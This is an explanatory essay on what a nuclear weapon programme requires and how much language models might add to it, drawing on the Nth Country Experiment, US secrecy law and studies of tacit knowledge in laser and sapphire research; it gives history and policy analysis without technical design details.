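# Nuclear weapon design knowledge, nuclear capability, and the marginal uplift from language models

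## What it takes to have a nuclear weapon

A nuclear weapon is an explosive that takes its energy from reactions in the nuclei of atoms. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The basic physics has been in textbooks and histories for decades. AI companies train their systems on large amounts of such text, and those systems can explain in plain words why a chain reaction releases so much energy. How much closer does an explanation of how a nuclear weapon works bring a user to having one?

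Published sources differ on what most limits a nuclear weapon programme. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) draws on workshops that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, held with nuclear security specialists. It identifies access to nuclear material as the principal bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of hazardous knowledge. This is expert judgement, not a measurement, and the workshops covered only theft and sabotage at civil sites because assessing weapon development would require highly classified information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) are more worried. They argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapon programme has always needed, though they describe the formal model behind their scenarios as a heuristic, not a prediction. Both claims could be true, since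 a programme needs material and people.

### Language models and training text

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its developers run a very large body of writing, called the training text, through the program and adjust its internal numerical settings until the predictions improve. The training text includes books, scientific papers, web pages and computer code. The developers do not write the model's answers by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2025) likewise describes such systems as learning from recorded information without explicit programming.

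If nobody has ever written a skill down, a language model's training text does not contain it, though the model may be able to piece some of it together from related writing. Models can draw on somewhat more than their original training text, because developers also train them on examples of good answers and many systems can search the web or run calculations.

### Knowing, knowing how and being able

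A model can most directly pass on design information, which is the statements, equations and drawings, public or secret, that describe how a weapon works. Design information is a form of explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on by documents alone. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, and people gain it by practice or from someone who already has it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes both definitions from the sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons development.

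Someone can know the facts about a task and know how to do it, yet still be unable to do it. A person with a recipe for Christmas pudding knows what goes into it and in what order, while a cook who has made one every winter knows how to make it and can judge when it needs longer. In *Knowing How*, Cath (2019) retells a case from the philosopher Paul Snowdon in which an explosion destroys the world's supply of sugar. The cook still knows how to make the pudding but can no longer make one.

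Philosophers dispute what the case proves. Some reply that the cook keeps the ability because she could still make the pudding in normal circumstances, where there is sugar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a longer dispute over whether knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowing facts. In one difficult example, an instructor points to a swimmer and truly tells a pupil that she could swim that way too. The pupil has learned a fact but may still not know how to swim. An estimate of weapons risk does not depend on how these disputes are resolved. Even if ability means ability in normal circumstances, almost everyone lacks the ability to make a nuclear weapon, because they normally have no supply of the material it needs.

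Capability is therefore a particular actor's ability to produce a result with the people, materials, equipment and time it has. Marginal uplift is the difference an AI system makes to that actor's chance, speed or cost of success, compared with what the actor could do using libraries, search engines and hired experts. A clear explanation from a model adds little if the user could have found an equally clear one in a library.

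### The chain of requirements

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by the historian Michael Aaron Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists what a nation would need, besides the will, to acquire nuclear weapons. The list, which Dennis calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can build and run a very large construction project, and somewhere to build and test a device.

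The list covers design information only through the people who would produce or use it, and includes no documents. It also omits a means of delivery and the maintenance of finished weapons. With those two added, the requirements fall into seven groups.

| Requirement | What it consists of | Place in Dennis's list |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and money | Leaders willing to start the work and to go on paying for it | Money is on the list; the will is his starting assumption |
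| Fissile material | Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | First item, with processing plants further down |
| Design | A worked-out device that this particular actor could build | Only through the scientists and the computing power |
| Engineering and manufacture | Parts that match the design, and an organisation to make and assemble them | Specialists, institutions, a building site |
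| Grounds for confidence | A test, or some good substitute for one | A test site |
| Delivery | A means of carrying the weapon to its target | Absent |
| Upkeep | Staff, plants and money for as long as the weapon exists | Absent, though he raises it directly afterwards |

The decision to build a nuclear weapon is hard to reach. In Dennis's account of the American wartime project, the armed services at first showed little interest in a fission weapon, and a government committee on uranium accomplished little. Real work began in June 1940 under Vannevar Bush, who headed the new National Defense Research Committee. Bush asked three separate committees of the National Academy of Sciences to study the question, and he returned to President Roosevelt only after the third had reported that a weapon was feasible within a reasonable time. Roosevelt gave his first approval in October 1941. At about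 the same time Germany, where chemists had discovered fission, decided against a comparable project, although much the same physics was available there.

No nuclear explosive is possible without highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *About IPFM* calls the key ingredients. Arms control specialists usually mean these two substances by "fissile material", and that is the sense used here. The US nuclear regulator's glossary entry, NRC's *Fissile material*, defines the term more broadly as a nuclide, or type of atomic nucleus, that can split after capturing a slow neutron. An actor must either produce the material in industrial plants or get it from somebody who has. Even Allison and Herzog, who expect AI to erode other barriers, credit the difficulty of acquiring this material and the visibility of the plants with keeping the odds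 of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War.

Carrigan judges that most of the explicit knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon is already available to states. Building one also takes engineering work, which the Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent, the physicists expected the difficulty to lie in producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks.

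Wigner held an extreme form of the view that material is the bottleneck. Material was hard to get, as he believed, but he wrongly inferred that the rest was easy.

The people who made up the shortfall had never built a bomb, but Dennis points out that they brought explicit and tacit knowledge from many older fields, including metallurgy and experimental physics. Some of it came from amateur radio, a hobby so common among technically minded American men between the wars that many physicists arrived already able to solder, trace faults in vacuum tubes and read a circuit diagram.

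A nuclear weapon is credible when its owner and its adversaries have good reason to believe it will reach its target and work. A device that its builders expect to work still falls short of that. The United States tested one of its two wartime designs in New Mexico in July 1945, in part because its makers were unsure of it. It used the other without testing it. Dennis attributes this to a shortage of material, since the country could not produce enough for another weapon of that type until the following January. The requirements therefore depend on one another, as a shortage of material can prevent a test.

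How confident an actor must be that its weapon will work depends on what the weapon is for. A government that wants to deter an attack has to convince other governments that its weapon works, and the weapon has to fit on an aircraft or missile. An actor that only wants to frighten or harm people might accept much less certainty. Testing and delivery would then be less demanding, but the actor would still need fissile material.

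Nuclear weapons need upkeep for as long as a state keeps them. Dennis calls them "fragile objects" and says that just maintaining them takes an elaborate support system costing millions, if not billions, of dollars a year. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly describes a weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that can unravel, with tacit knowledge eroding as it does. He is writing about how to make disarmament last, but the same reasoning shows what a state must prevent if it wants to keep its weapons. According to Kristensen and Korda, all nine nuclear-armed states continued modernising their arsenals in 2025.

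These requirements form a chain in the sense that an actor that meets all but one has no usable weapon, but they need not be met one after another. *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Pilat's summary of an October 2014 workshop in Washington, records the point that a state may work on the weapon itself while it produces the material or afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme needs eight years to produce material and three years, running alongside, to settle a design. An assistant that cut the design work to one year would save money and perhaps staff, but the weapon would arrive no sooner because the material would still take eight years. Material production is the bottleneck in this example, meaning the requirement that sets how long the whole effort takes. In other programmes, the bottleneck is the requirement the actor is least likely to meet at all.

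### Four threat actors

A threat actor is the person, group or state whose chance of success is being estimated. The answer to the opening question varies so much between actors that an estimate is hard to use unless it specifies the actor. Four types of actor cover most of the range.

The **lone novice** has a general education, a computer and ordinary savings, but no laboratory training. People who worry about what a chatbot might explain tend to imagine this user. An explanation helps the novice with only one of the seven requirements, and only in part, because understanding how a device works is much less than having a design that could be built.

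An **organised non-state group** has members, money and some ability to hire or recruit specialists. It can divide up work and keep at it for years. It lacks the protection of a state, so it has no lawful reason to own large plants and must hide whatever it builds. Specialists disagree about how far such a group could get. Participants in Pilat's workshop reached no consensus on whether companies and other non-state actors could have latency, their term for having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and expertise for a weapon but not the finished weapon. Every programme that has so far produced a nuclear weapon belonged to a state, so history provides little evidence on the question.

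A state with a civil nuclear industry starts much further along. Pilat reports that the workshop widely viewed Japan as having significant latency because of its nuclear fuel cycle, delivery systems and experts. Participants noted that if Japan chose to build nuclear weapons, it would still have to build a force that could survive a Chinese attack and strike back.

South Africa built nuclear weapons, which its government dismantled in the early 1990s. Carrigan writes that in the 1950s the country had home-educated scientists who understood the theory of a peaceful nuclear programme but did not yet know how to build or run one. It sent people to American and European laboratories, largely to train in peaceful technologies, and they returned to build up the national programme. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

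The term "civil nuclear industry" can be too broad, though. The political scientist Scott Sagan objects that studies of nuclear capability have too often counted general industrial strength and experience with research reactors, when what matters is whether a state has the specific facilities that make fissile material. He warns against exaggerating the number of states that could build a weapon quickly. A country with power stations and good engineers but no facilities for making fissile material still lacks a major requirement for a weapon.

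Dennis argues that for states, a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. But a state with resources, time, a civil nuclear power programme and the determination to make weapons a priority will be difficult to stop, he writes, citing North Korea. If he is right, an AI system that could supply some of the missing skill would mainly save such a state time, leaving other governments less of the time he thinks they need to respond. His argument does not settle whether the same gap would merely slow a novice or a small group, which have far less money and fewer people for trial and error.

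An **established nuclear power** has met all seven requirements at least once. Its difficulties are with upkeep and renewal, and it can know how to do something it cannot currently do. Scheber (2025) quotes a September 2008 white paper in which the US secretaries of defense and energy said the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty without the capability to produce a new warhead. Scheber, who regards the state of the production plants as a danger to American security, maintains that this was still true when he wrote. That is one analyst's judgement, and it depends partly on what counts as a new warhead. But he describes a shortage of working facilities in a country that has designed nuclear weapons since the 1940s.

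## What open literature can and cannot teach about weapon design

Published text can help more directly with design than with the other requirements for a nuclear weapon. The best evidence of how far it can help comes from a secret experiment at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads. Between 1964 and 1967, the laboratory had a few young physicists try to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for the unknown countries that might follow the four that had tested nuclear weapons when the work began.

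### The Nth Country Experiment

According to Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half-time in May 1964, and Robert Selden, an Army research associate, joined them full-time in March 1965. All three had received doctorates in physics in 1964, and none had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics, though he remembered an exhibit that used mousetraps and ping-pong balls to imitate a chain reaction. Selden had taken one semester of experimental nuclear physics and attended a three-hour Army presentation on the effects of nuclear weapons.

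The three physicists could use any unclassified information. They sent written questions to a committee of Livermore staff, who acted as the imaginary country's support staff. When the physicists described an experiment they wanted, the committee told them how it would have come out. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, add that these answers also had to rest on open literature, and that the committee never volunteered anything. Frank compared it to a New Englander who tells a tourist that this road goes to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way. The committee insisted on written exchanges because a raised eyebrow could have given something away.

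This isolation was incomplete, since the three worked on the site of a weapons laboratory. They kept a list of possible leaks, including a colleague's remark about thermonuclear weapons that Dobson cut short. They thought the laboratory's open days had taught them nothing useful.

The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took almost three, and the physicists kept underestimating how long they needed. They had a first complete design by December 1965, then spent another year on calculations and a final version. Frank puts the total effort at three person-years, and Dobson and colleagues say that almost half of it went into the final report and other documentation. The physicists later judged that a public study from 1960 already showed an understanding of the basic concepts, which they counted as the first level of understanding. Putting numbers to those concepts and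 working out how a device would behave took longer. They also recalled that much of the difficulty was in finding the right questions to ask.

In April 1967 the laboratory tested the design by calculation, and the committee baked the designers a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Frank later told the designers that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. Dobson recalled that quotation decades later, but a document from the time supports the general verdict. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967) told State Department colleagues that the three had achieved a workable design.

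Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design were more guarded. They ran calculations with computer programs the three designers did not have, and the results disagreed with some of the designers' predictions. The reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield, the size of the explosion, was unwarranted, while the designers believed their device was credible without a test. The Department of Energy has withheld most of the critique, so outsiders cannot tell how large the disagreement was. The result is good evidence that capable physicists could produce a workable design on paper from library sources, but weaker evidence that they could know how well it would perform.

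*No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) describes the experiment as showing that three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working bomb. They were beginners at weapon design but far from ordinary readers. According to the National Security Archive, when Frank was asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

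### What the experiment left out

Participants were to assume that they could have any material made into any shape, a rule whose stated purpose was to keep manufacture and procurement out of the experiment. Dobson and colleagues also say that the laboratory set aside engineering, the politics of treaties, and the production of nuclear material, which they call the first major technical problem.

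The experiment therefore tested only part of one of the seven requirements, since its rules assumed that the country could build whatever the physicists designed. According to the National Security Archive, the final documents apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to work from. But no shop tried, so the designers never had to change a drawing because a part came out wrong, and no device was detonated. Nobody asked them for a weapon that a missile could carry, and theirs was too big for one, although an aircraft could have carried it. The laboratory used "credible" to describe a design that ought to work, which is a much lower standard than a weapon must meet to convince an adversary.

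The laboratory tested only the design work and excluded plutonium production, which would have cost far more. According to the National Security Archive, an appendix to the summary report lists plutonium production as the major expense and cites a typical estimate of $60 million to build the plants and about $10 million a year to run them, in 1960s dollars, with several hundred people on the payroll. If "several hundred" means 300, the entire design effort took 1 per cent of the labour needed to run the plants for one year. This rough comparison somewhat understates the design effort, because good physicists are harder to find than plant workers and because it leaves out the engineers who would have turned the drawings into parts.

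Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes from the experiment that the limiting factor is fissile material, not scientific know-how. That may well be true, but the experiment could not have shown it. It assumed that both the material and the practical know-how of manufacture were available, so it could not measure how hard either is to get. The cost estimate is better evidence for the conclusion than the design is.

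It is less clear whether the experiment makes design look too easy or too hard. The three had help that a poor country might have lacked. Fulton notes that they could have calculations run on Livermore's computers, and experienced weapon designers answered their questions, though only with public facts. But they worked part-time for much of the period and could not discuss their ideas with anyone outside the team. Frank thought they missed the "vital feedback process" of defending their work before a larger group of talented colleagues. A government serious about building a weapon would have hired more people and let them discuss their work with each other.

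### The dispute over secrecy

The argument over whether secrecy protects anything began before the first nuclear test. In June 1945, scientists at the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project wrote that the bomb could not remain an exclusively American secret for more than a few years (quoted in Esposito, 2008, *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*).

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government itself published a history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report, as it became known, covered the general physics, the organisation and the main approaches to producing material, but left out the details of the weapon. The argument for releasing it was that citizens needed information to decide on atomic policy. People who had worked on the project could also use it to see how much they were now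 free to say. Critics thought it gave too much away, and a Russian edition came out early in 1946. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it also had spies inside the project, so we can't tell from its success how much the report helped.

Esposito recounts that lawmakers first intended to let basic science circulate freely, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended up as a programme for controlling information. The Act created a legal category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has formally declassified or removed from the category. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025),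 the word "design" was added only in the revised Act of 1954, and Restricted Data need not come from the government or from research it paid for.

Most official secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody creates it, a principle lawyers call "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this holds even when a student works the information out alone. Anyone who passes it on intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so, can go to prison, and the government can ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

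Under this rule, what the Livermore physicists wrote became Secret Restricted Data, and they needed security clearances to write it, even though they read only public documents. Someone at the time joked that their briefing belonged in a new category, "Unclassified-Restricted Data". The Department of Energy still withholds their list of public sources, which makes some sense because knowing which publications proved useful would save a reader much of the searching.

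A decade later, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, made the same point in public. In 1976 he wrote a paper describing an atomic bomb, using only public sources. He said he wanted to show that if an average student could do it, the government needed to guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him on the condition that Dyson would supply nothing classified. Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* relates that Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. The speed with which a twenty-year-old had collected the information gave Dyson "the shivers". Zhang and Henderson add that the government classified the paper. The episode is better evidence of how quickly the information could be found than of whether the design would have worked, since an A from a physicist counts for much less than a weapons laboratory's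 calculations.

The law was tested in 1979 over an article about the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees for the article, which he wrote for the magazine *The Progressive*, and he maintained that everything in it came from unclassified sources. The government answered that it contained Restricted Data, and argued in a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal that this would be true even of parts that were Morland's own original work. The government saw the danger in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The magazine later printed expert affidavits in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. In one, an expert found a significant amount of properly classified information in the article. In another, an expert called its account of the central idea very qualitative.

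Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, records that the court temporarily barred publication of the magazine's article on 9 March. Later that month Judge Warren issued a preliminary injunction pending a full trial. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He found no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details. In September, before any trial, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. *U.S. v. The Progressive* describes the case as an initial win for the government that ended in a legal defeat.

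This history only partly supports each side of the dispute. Secrecy did not stop three newcomers at Livermore, and it failed in 1979 once a second person had put the pieces together. It did slow the newcomers, who had to work out for themselves which questions mattered. Frank, introducing the Livermore briefing, said that after the war many people believed the secret of the bomb could be passed to another country on a few pieces of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring understanding was much harder and at least as important. If he was right, a leaked document does less harm than defenders of secrecy fear, and the public literature leaves out more than their critics suppose.

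### What this means for training text

A language model learns from the same kind of material that Dobson, Phillips and Morland read, plus later publications. That material has gaps because governments have withheld much of the relevant work for eighty years. It also has errors because outside authors guess and later authors copy the guesses, so a model trained to predict text can pick up a popular mistake as readily as a fact. At the Livermore briefings, someone asked whether any public document had been particularly misleading, but the Department of Energy has withheld the answer.

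The three physicists could check a doubtful claim by calculating, or by asking the committee how an experiment would have turned out. A model connected to other software can also calculate, but it has no committee of weapon designers to ask, and it may be unable to tell which published source is right when they disagree. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* cites Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist, who argues that a model is only as good as its training data. There is a separate dispute over whether anyone can learn much by testing a model that has never seen secret data.

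Khlaaf's point needs qualifying because a model can combine what it has read. Fast Company describes language models as doing what Phillips did, only faster and more broadly. Phillips's collecting of information alarmed Dyson, and in 1979 the government tried to suppress a combination of facts that were, by Morland's account, already public. If putting the pieces together is the hard part, a model that does it in minutes removes a real obstacle, and people well outside the top quarter of physicists might get further than before.

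Zhang and Henderson draw a legal conclusion from the same idea. They think a model that assembles weapon information from public sources may well be communicating Restricted Data, and that the weights of an openly released model could themselves be "born secret" if users can extract such information from them. They reason from a preliminary injunction that does not bind other courts. They also wonder whether restricting information is still the right tool if anyone with a capable model can reconstruct it.

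On a less alarming reading, a language model that assembles published design information adds little, because people could already do this with few resources. Three people did it in the 1960s with a library, punched cards and someone to answer their letters. An assistant that did all their work would have saved the imaginary country three person-years, but the country would still have needed its plutonium plants and the several hundred people to run them. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point in contrasting nuclear security with biosecurity and cybersecurity. It says that physical barriers and long-established security systems limit how much AI can add to the risk to nuclear materials and facilities.

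A language model would probably add little for a state with its own physicists, since such a state could repeat the Livermore exercise without one. The model would save some time and perhaps help with secrecy, because fewer people would need to know. A lone novice might gain much more understanding than he could have gained in a library, but he would struggle to notice the model's mistakes. At Livermore, weapon designers with better programs disagreed with three good physicists about how the physicists' device would perform. A novice working alone with a chatbot would have no such experts to challenge his conclusions.

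## Tacit knowledge: what it is and how much of it text can carry

A novice working alone with a chatbot would lack both expert critics and the skill that people gain by doing a job. Scholars disagree about how much of that skill anyone could write down.

### From knowing how to tacit knowledge

In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He argued against the idea that a skilled person first consults a rule and then applies it. People can consult a rule well or badly, so if doing it well required a further rule, using that rule would require another, and nobody could ever start. A person must therefore be able to act sensibly at some point without consulting a rule.

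The sociologist Harry Collins makes a similar point about algebra in *The TEA Set* (1974). A teacher can state the rules for solving an equation in a week of lessons, he argues, but the pupil must already know how to use symbols. She must know that an x in chalk means the same as an x in ink, and that x can stand for one number in this problem and another in the next. A full list of such understandings would become a list of every past use of x, and it still would not tell her how to use x in the next problem.

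These arguments show that every written instruction depends on some skill the reader already has, but not that the skill is rare. Most adults can use an ax, and most physicists can read a circuit diagram, so Ryle's argument alone gives no reason to doubt that a book could teach someone to make a weapon.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, gave tacit knowledge its name and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis points out that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared that governments would take over the planning of science, and if scientific knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, only working scientists could manage research. That purpose doesn't make the remark false, but the remark is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has asked the expert, that the expert can't find the words, or that no words could convey the knowledge.

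*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the article MacKenzie wrote with Spinardi, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated completely explicitly". This definition deliberately covers all three. The word "completely" allows for a skill that is partly written down. "Has not been" includes things that somebody could write down tomorrow, so knowledge can be tacit in one decade and explicit in the next.

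### Learning to build a laser

Collins had already studied a case in which it was easy to tell whether documents were enough, because the laser a laboratory built either worked or didn't. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated this new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1968, and kept it classified for two years before announcing it in 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the North American scientists from whom the technique had come.

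Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable. People learned to build one through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff, often going back after a first attempt had failed. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. Collins twice heard of people who had failed to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

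Collins did not claim that building the device from documents was impossible, since a laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything. He also thought the field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was new and experimental. Secrecy was part of the explanation too. Scientists wrote the early articles mainly to establish that they had got there first, and competing laboratories would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything, as the Livermore committee had done with its three physicists. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory tried to follow it, the staff first telephoned its authors to check the figures. Collins did not yet know how that attempt would turn out.

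Other things were missing from the articles because nobody had realised that they mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* interview, Collins describes how someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand a heavy component on the bench, which made the wire to the laser too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the component close. One British laboratory spent perhaps six months and £2,000, by Collins's estimate, struggling to machine its electrodes as precisely as it thought the published equations required. Another had shaped them roughly with a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. A sentence or two from the right person would have solved either problem.

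### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it from becoming explicit. **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. **Collective** tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society.

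People may leave relational knowledge unwritten because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, says that much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. Fuller and franker articles could therefore have replaced many of the visits, which changes the lesson of his own study. Other readers have understood him differently. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, gives the craft knowledge that passes between laboratories as an example of collective knowledge. If so, text would be much less able to convey it.

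More text can supply relational knowledge if someone who has it writes it down. A language model has an advantage over an article because the builder can describe what went wrong and ask why, but he may leave out the detail that matters. The man with the long wire did not know that its length was important, so he would have had no reason to mention it. A model could warn him if other builders had recorded the same mistake, and it might work out the problem from general physics if he described his setup fully enough. It has much less information to use when the people who know have not shared it, or when nobody has yet noticed that something matters.

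Somatic knowledge is harder to pass on in words because of the limits of the human body, though Collins thinks scientists could in principle describe it. A cyclist on the Moon, where things fall slowly, might have time to follow written rules for balancing, but on Earth he would fall before he could apply them, and more rules would not help. A coach who watched him and suggested changes might spare him some falls. A language model could do a little of this for someone learning to weld or machine metal, if the learner described his failures well, but he would still have to practise. Engineers can sometimes remove the need for practice by building a skill into equipment, but the learner then needs that equipment.

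Collins thinks collective knowledge is the kind that nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee". His example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the work, but how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable depends on the people who make, sell and eat bread. He thinks newcomers learn such standards by living among the people who hold them.

Language models challenge this view. Collins uses language as an example of collective knowledge, and he wrote in 2000 that people pass on the ability to form acceptable sentences only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Models now form acceptable sentences after training on text, though nobody gave them the full rules. A very large body of writing can evidently carry some collective knowledge in its examples, even when it never states the rules. Collins could reply that fluent writing is only part of what a member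 of a society understands, and he allowed that some genius might one day explain the social part too.

His view is more plausible for small groups of specialists than for whole societies. Millions of people have written publicly in ordinary English, but only a few dozen know the standards of a weapons laboratory, such as which discrepancies between a calculation and a measurement matter, and they have written mostly in secret reports or not at all. A model's command of English grammar is therefore weak evidence that it has learned those standards.

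Nobody can say how much of a weapon builder's skill is of each kind. Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them.

### Inferring tacit knowledge in weapons work

Archives do not record tacit knowledge, so historians have to infer it. Besides drawing on the history of wartime Los Alamos, MacKenzie and Spinardi ask experts to explain their judgement and note where they can no longer explain it. They also look at what happened when people tried to copy a weapon from documents.

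For the first, they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists, about unclassified matters. The designers used very large computer programs, but said that the programs only approximated reality and that an experienced person had a feel for which results to trust. Several called the work an art. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". The interviewees estimated that a new designer with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. New designers spent much of that time working beside senior designers, who criticised their proposals.

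Many of the designers had a motive to stress judgement. They opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban looked more dangerous if weapons depended on judgement that only tests could maintain. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the role of judgement was not denied by the minority who favoured a ban, or by the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This answers the suspicion of special pleading fairly well. They accept a stronger objection, which is that almost everyone they interviewed had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and a simpler weapon might require less judgement.

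A machine might learn a rule that an expert cannot state. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that tacit knowledge was a major barrier to capturing human knowledge in intelligent machines, many such machines ran on rules that programmers had drawn out of experts in interviews, so an expert who could not state his rules was a serious obstacle. A language model can learn from examples without stated rules, but it needs those examples. Nuclear weapon designers formed their judgement partly on the results of nuclear tests, and governments keep most of the detailed results secret.

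The second method looks at attempts to copy an existing weapon. If documents were enough, people who had the material and a detailed plan should find it straightforward to build a copy. Otherwise, they would have to recreate the missing skill, and their copy might differ from the original. There is no reason in principle why recreating the skill should be easier than creating it the first time. Several national programmes that had another country's plans struggled for years, which fits the second prediction.

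A failed copy does not by itself show that the copiers lacked know-how. They may have known how to do the work but had poor equipment or too little material, or managers may not have given the project enough good staff. The document may have been wrong. The copiers may also have lacked explicit knowledge from another field, such as metallurgy, that was available in a library.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of this. Every national programme they studied had to produce its own fissile material while it worked on the weapon, so nobody knows how long the weapon would have taken with the material available from the start. Urgency, money, equipment and existing skills also affected the pace. They therefore refuse to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon". They still think the evidence as a whole favours an important role for tacit knowledge. That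 seems a fair reading, though the delays alone could not establish that role.

A dispute over sapphire shows how hard it is, even in an open science, to tell why other laboratories can't match a result. A crystal's quality factor is higher the more slowly its vibrations die away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that physicists in Moscow had for about twenty years claimed quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere had got much above 50 million. Western physicists may have lacked skill, the Russians may have had special crystals, or the Russian figures may have been wrong.

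Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they did not get a high figure on either visit. He left the Glasgow group a crystal. Over three weeks they tried twenty ways of suspending it and reached only about 20 million. When they asked him for help, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that this crystal had never been as good as he had told them. At least part of the failure came from this wrong description, which more skill could not have corrected. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work the group measured more than 100 million with both a Russian crystal and an American one. A member of the group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

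This is better evidence of tacit knowledge than a delay is. The American crystal shows that sapphire from outside Russia was also good enough, and the Stanford measurement suggests that the man from Glasgow had brought the skill with him. The laser study is equally strong evidence, because laboratories that had failed with their own equipment often succeeded after contact with someone who had already succeeded.

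But contact also passes on things that somebody could have written down. The Glasgow group learned from their visitor to use a shorter suspension and to spend less time pumping air out of the apparatus before each trial. Collins counts both as things the Russians had either kept to themselves or not thought worth mentioning. The group's leader said that the main lesson was patience. The group had been inclined to accept a figure after a morning of similar results, while the visitor would go on making tiny changes for days. Writing "be patient" in an article would probably have made little difference, because a reader cannot know how much patience is enough or whether a better result is possible.

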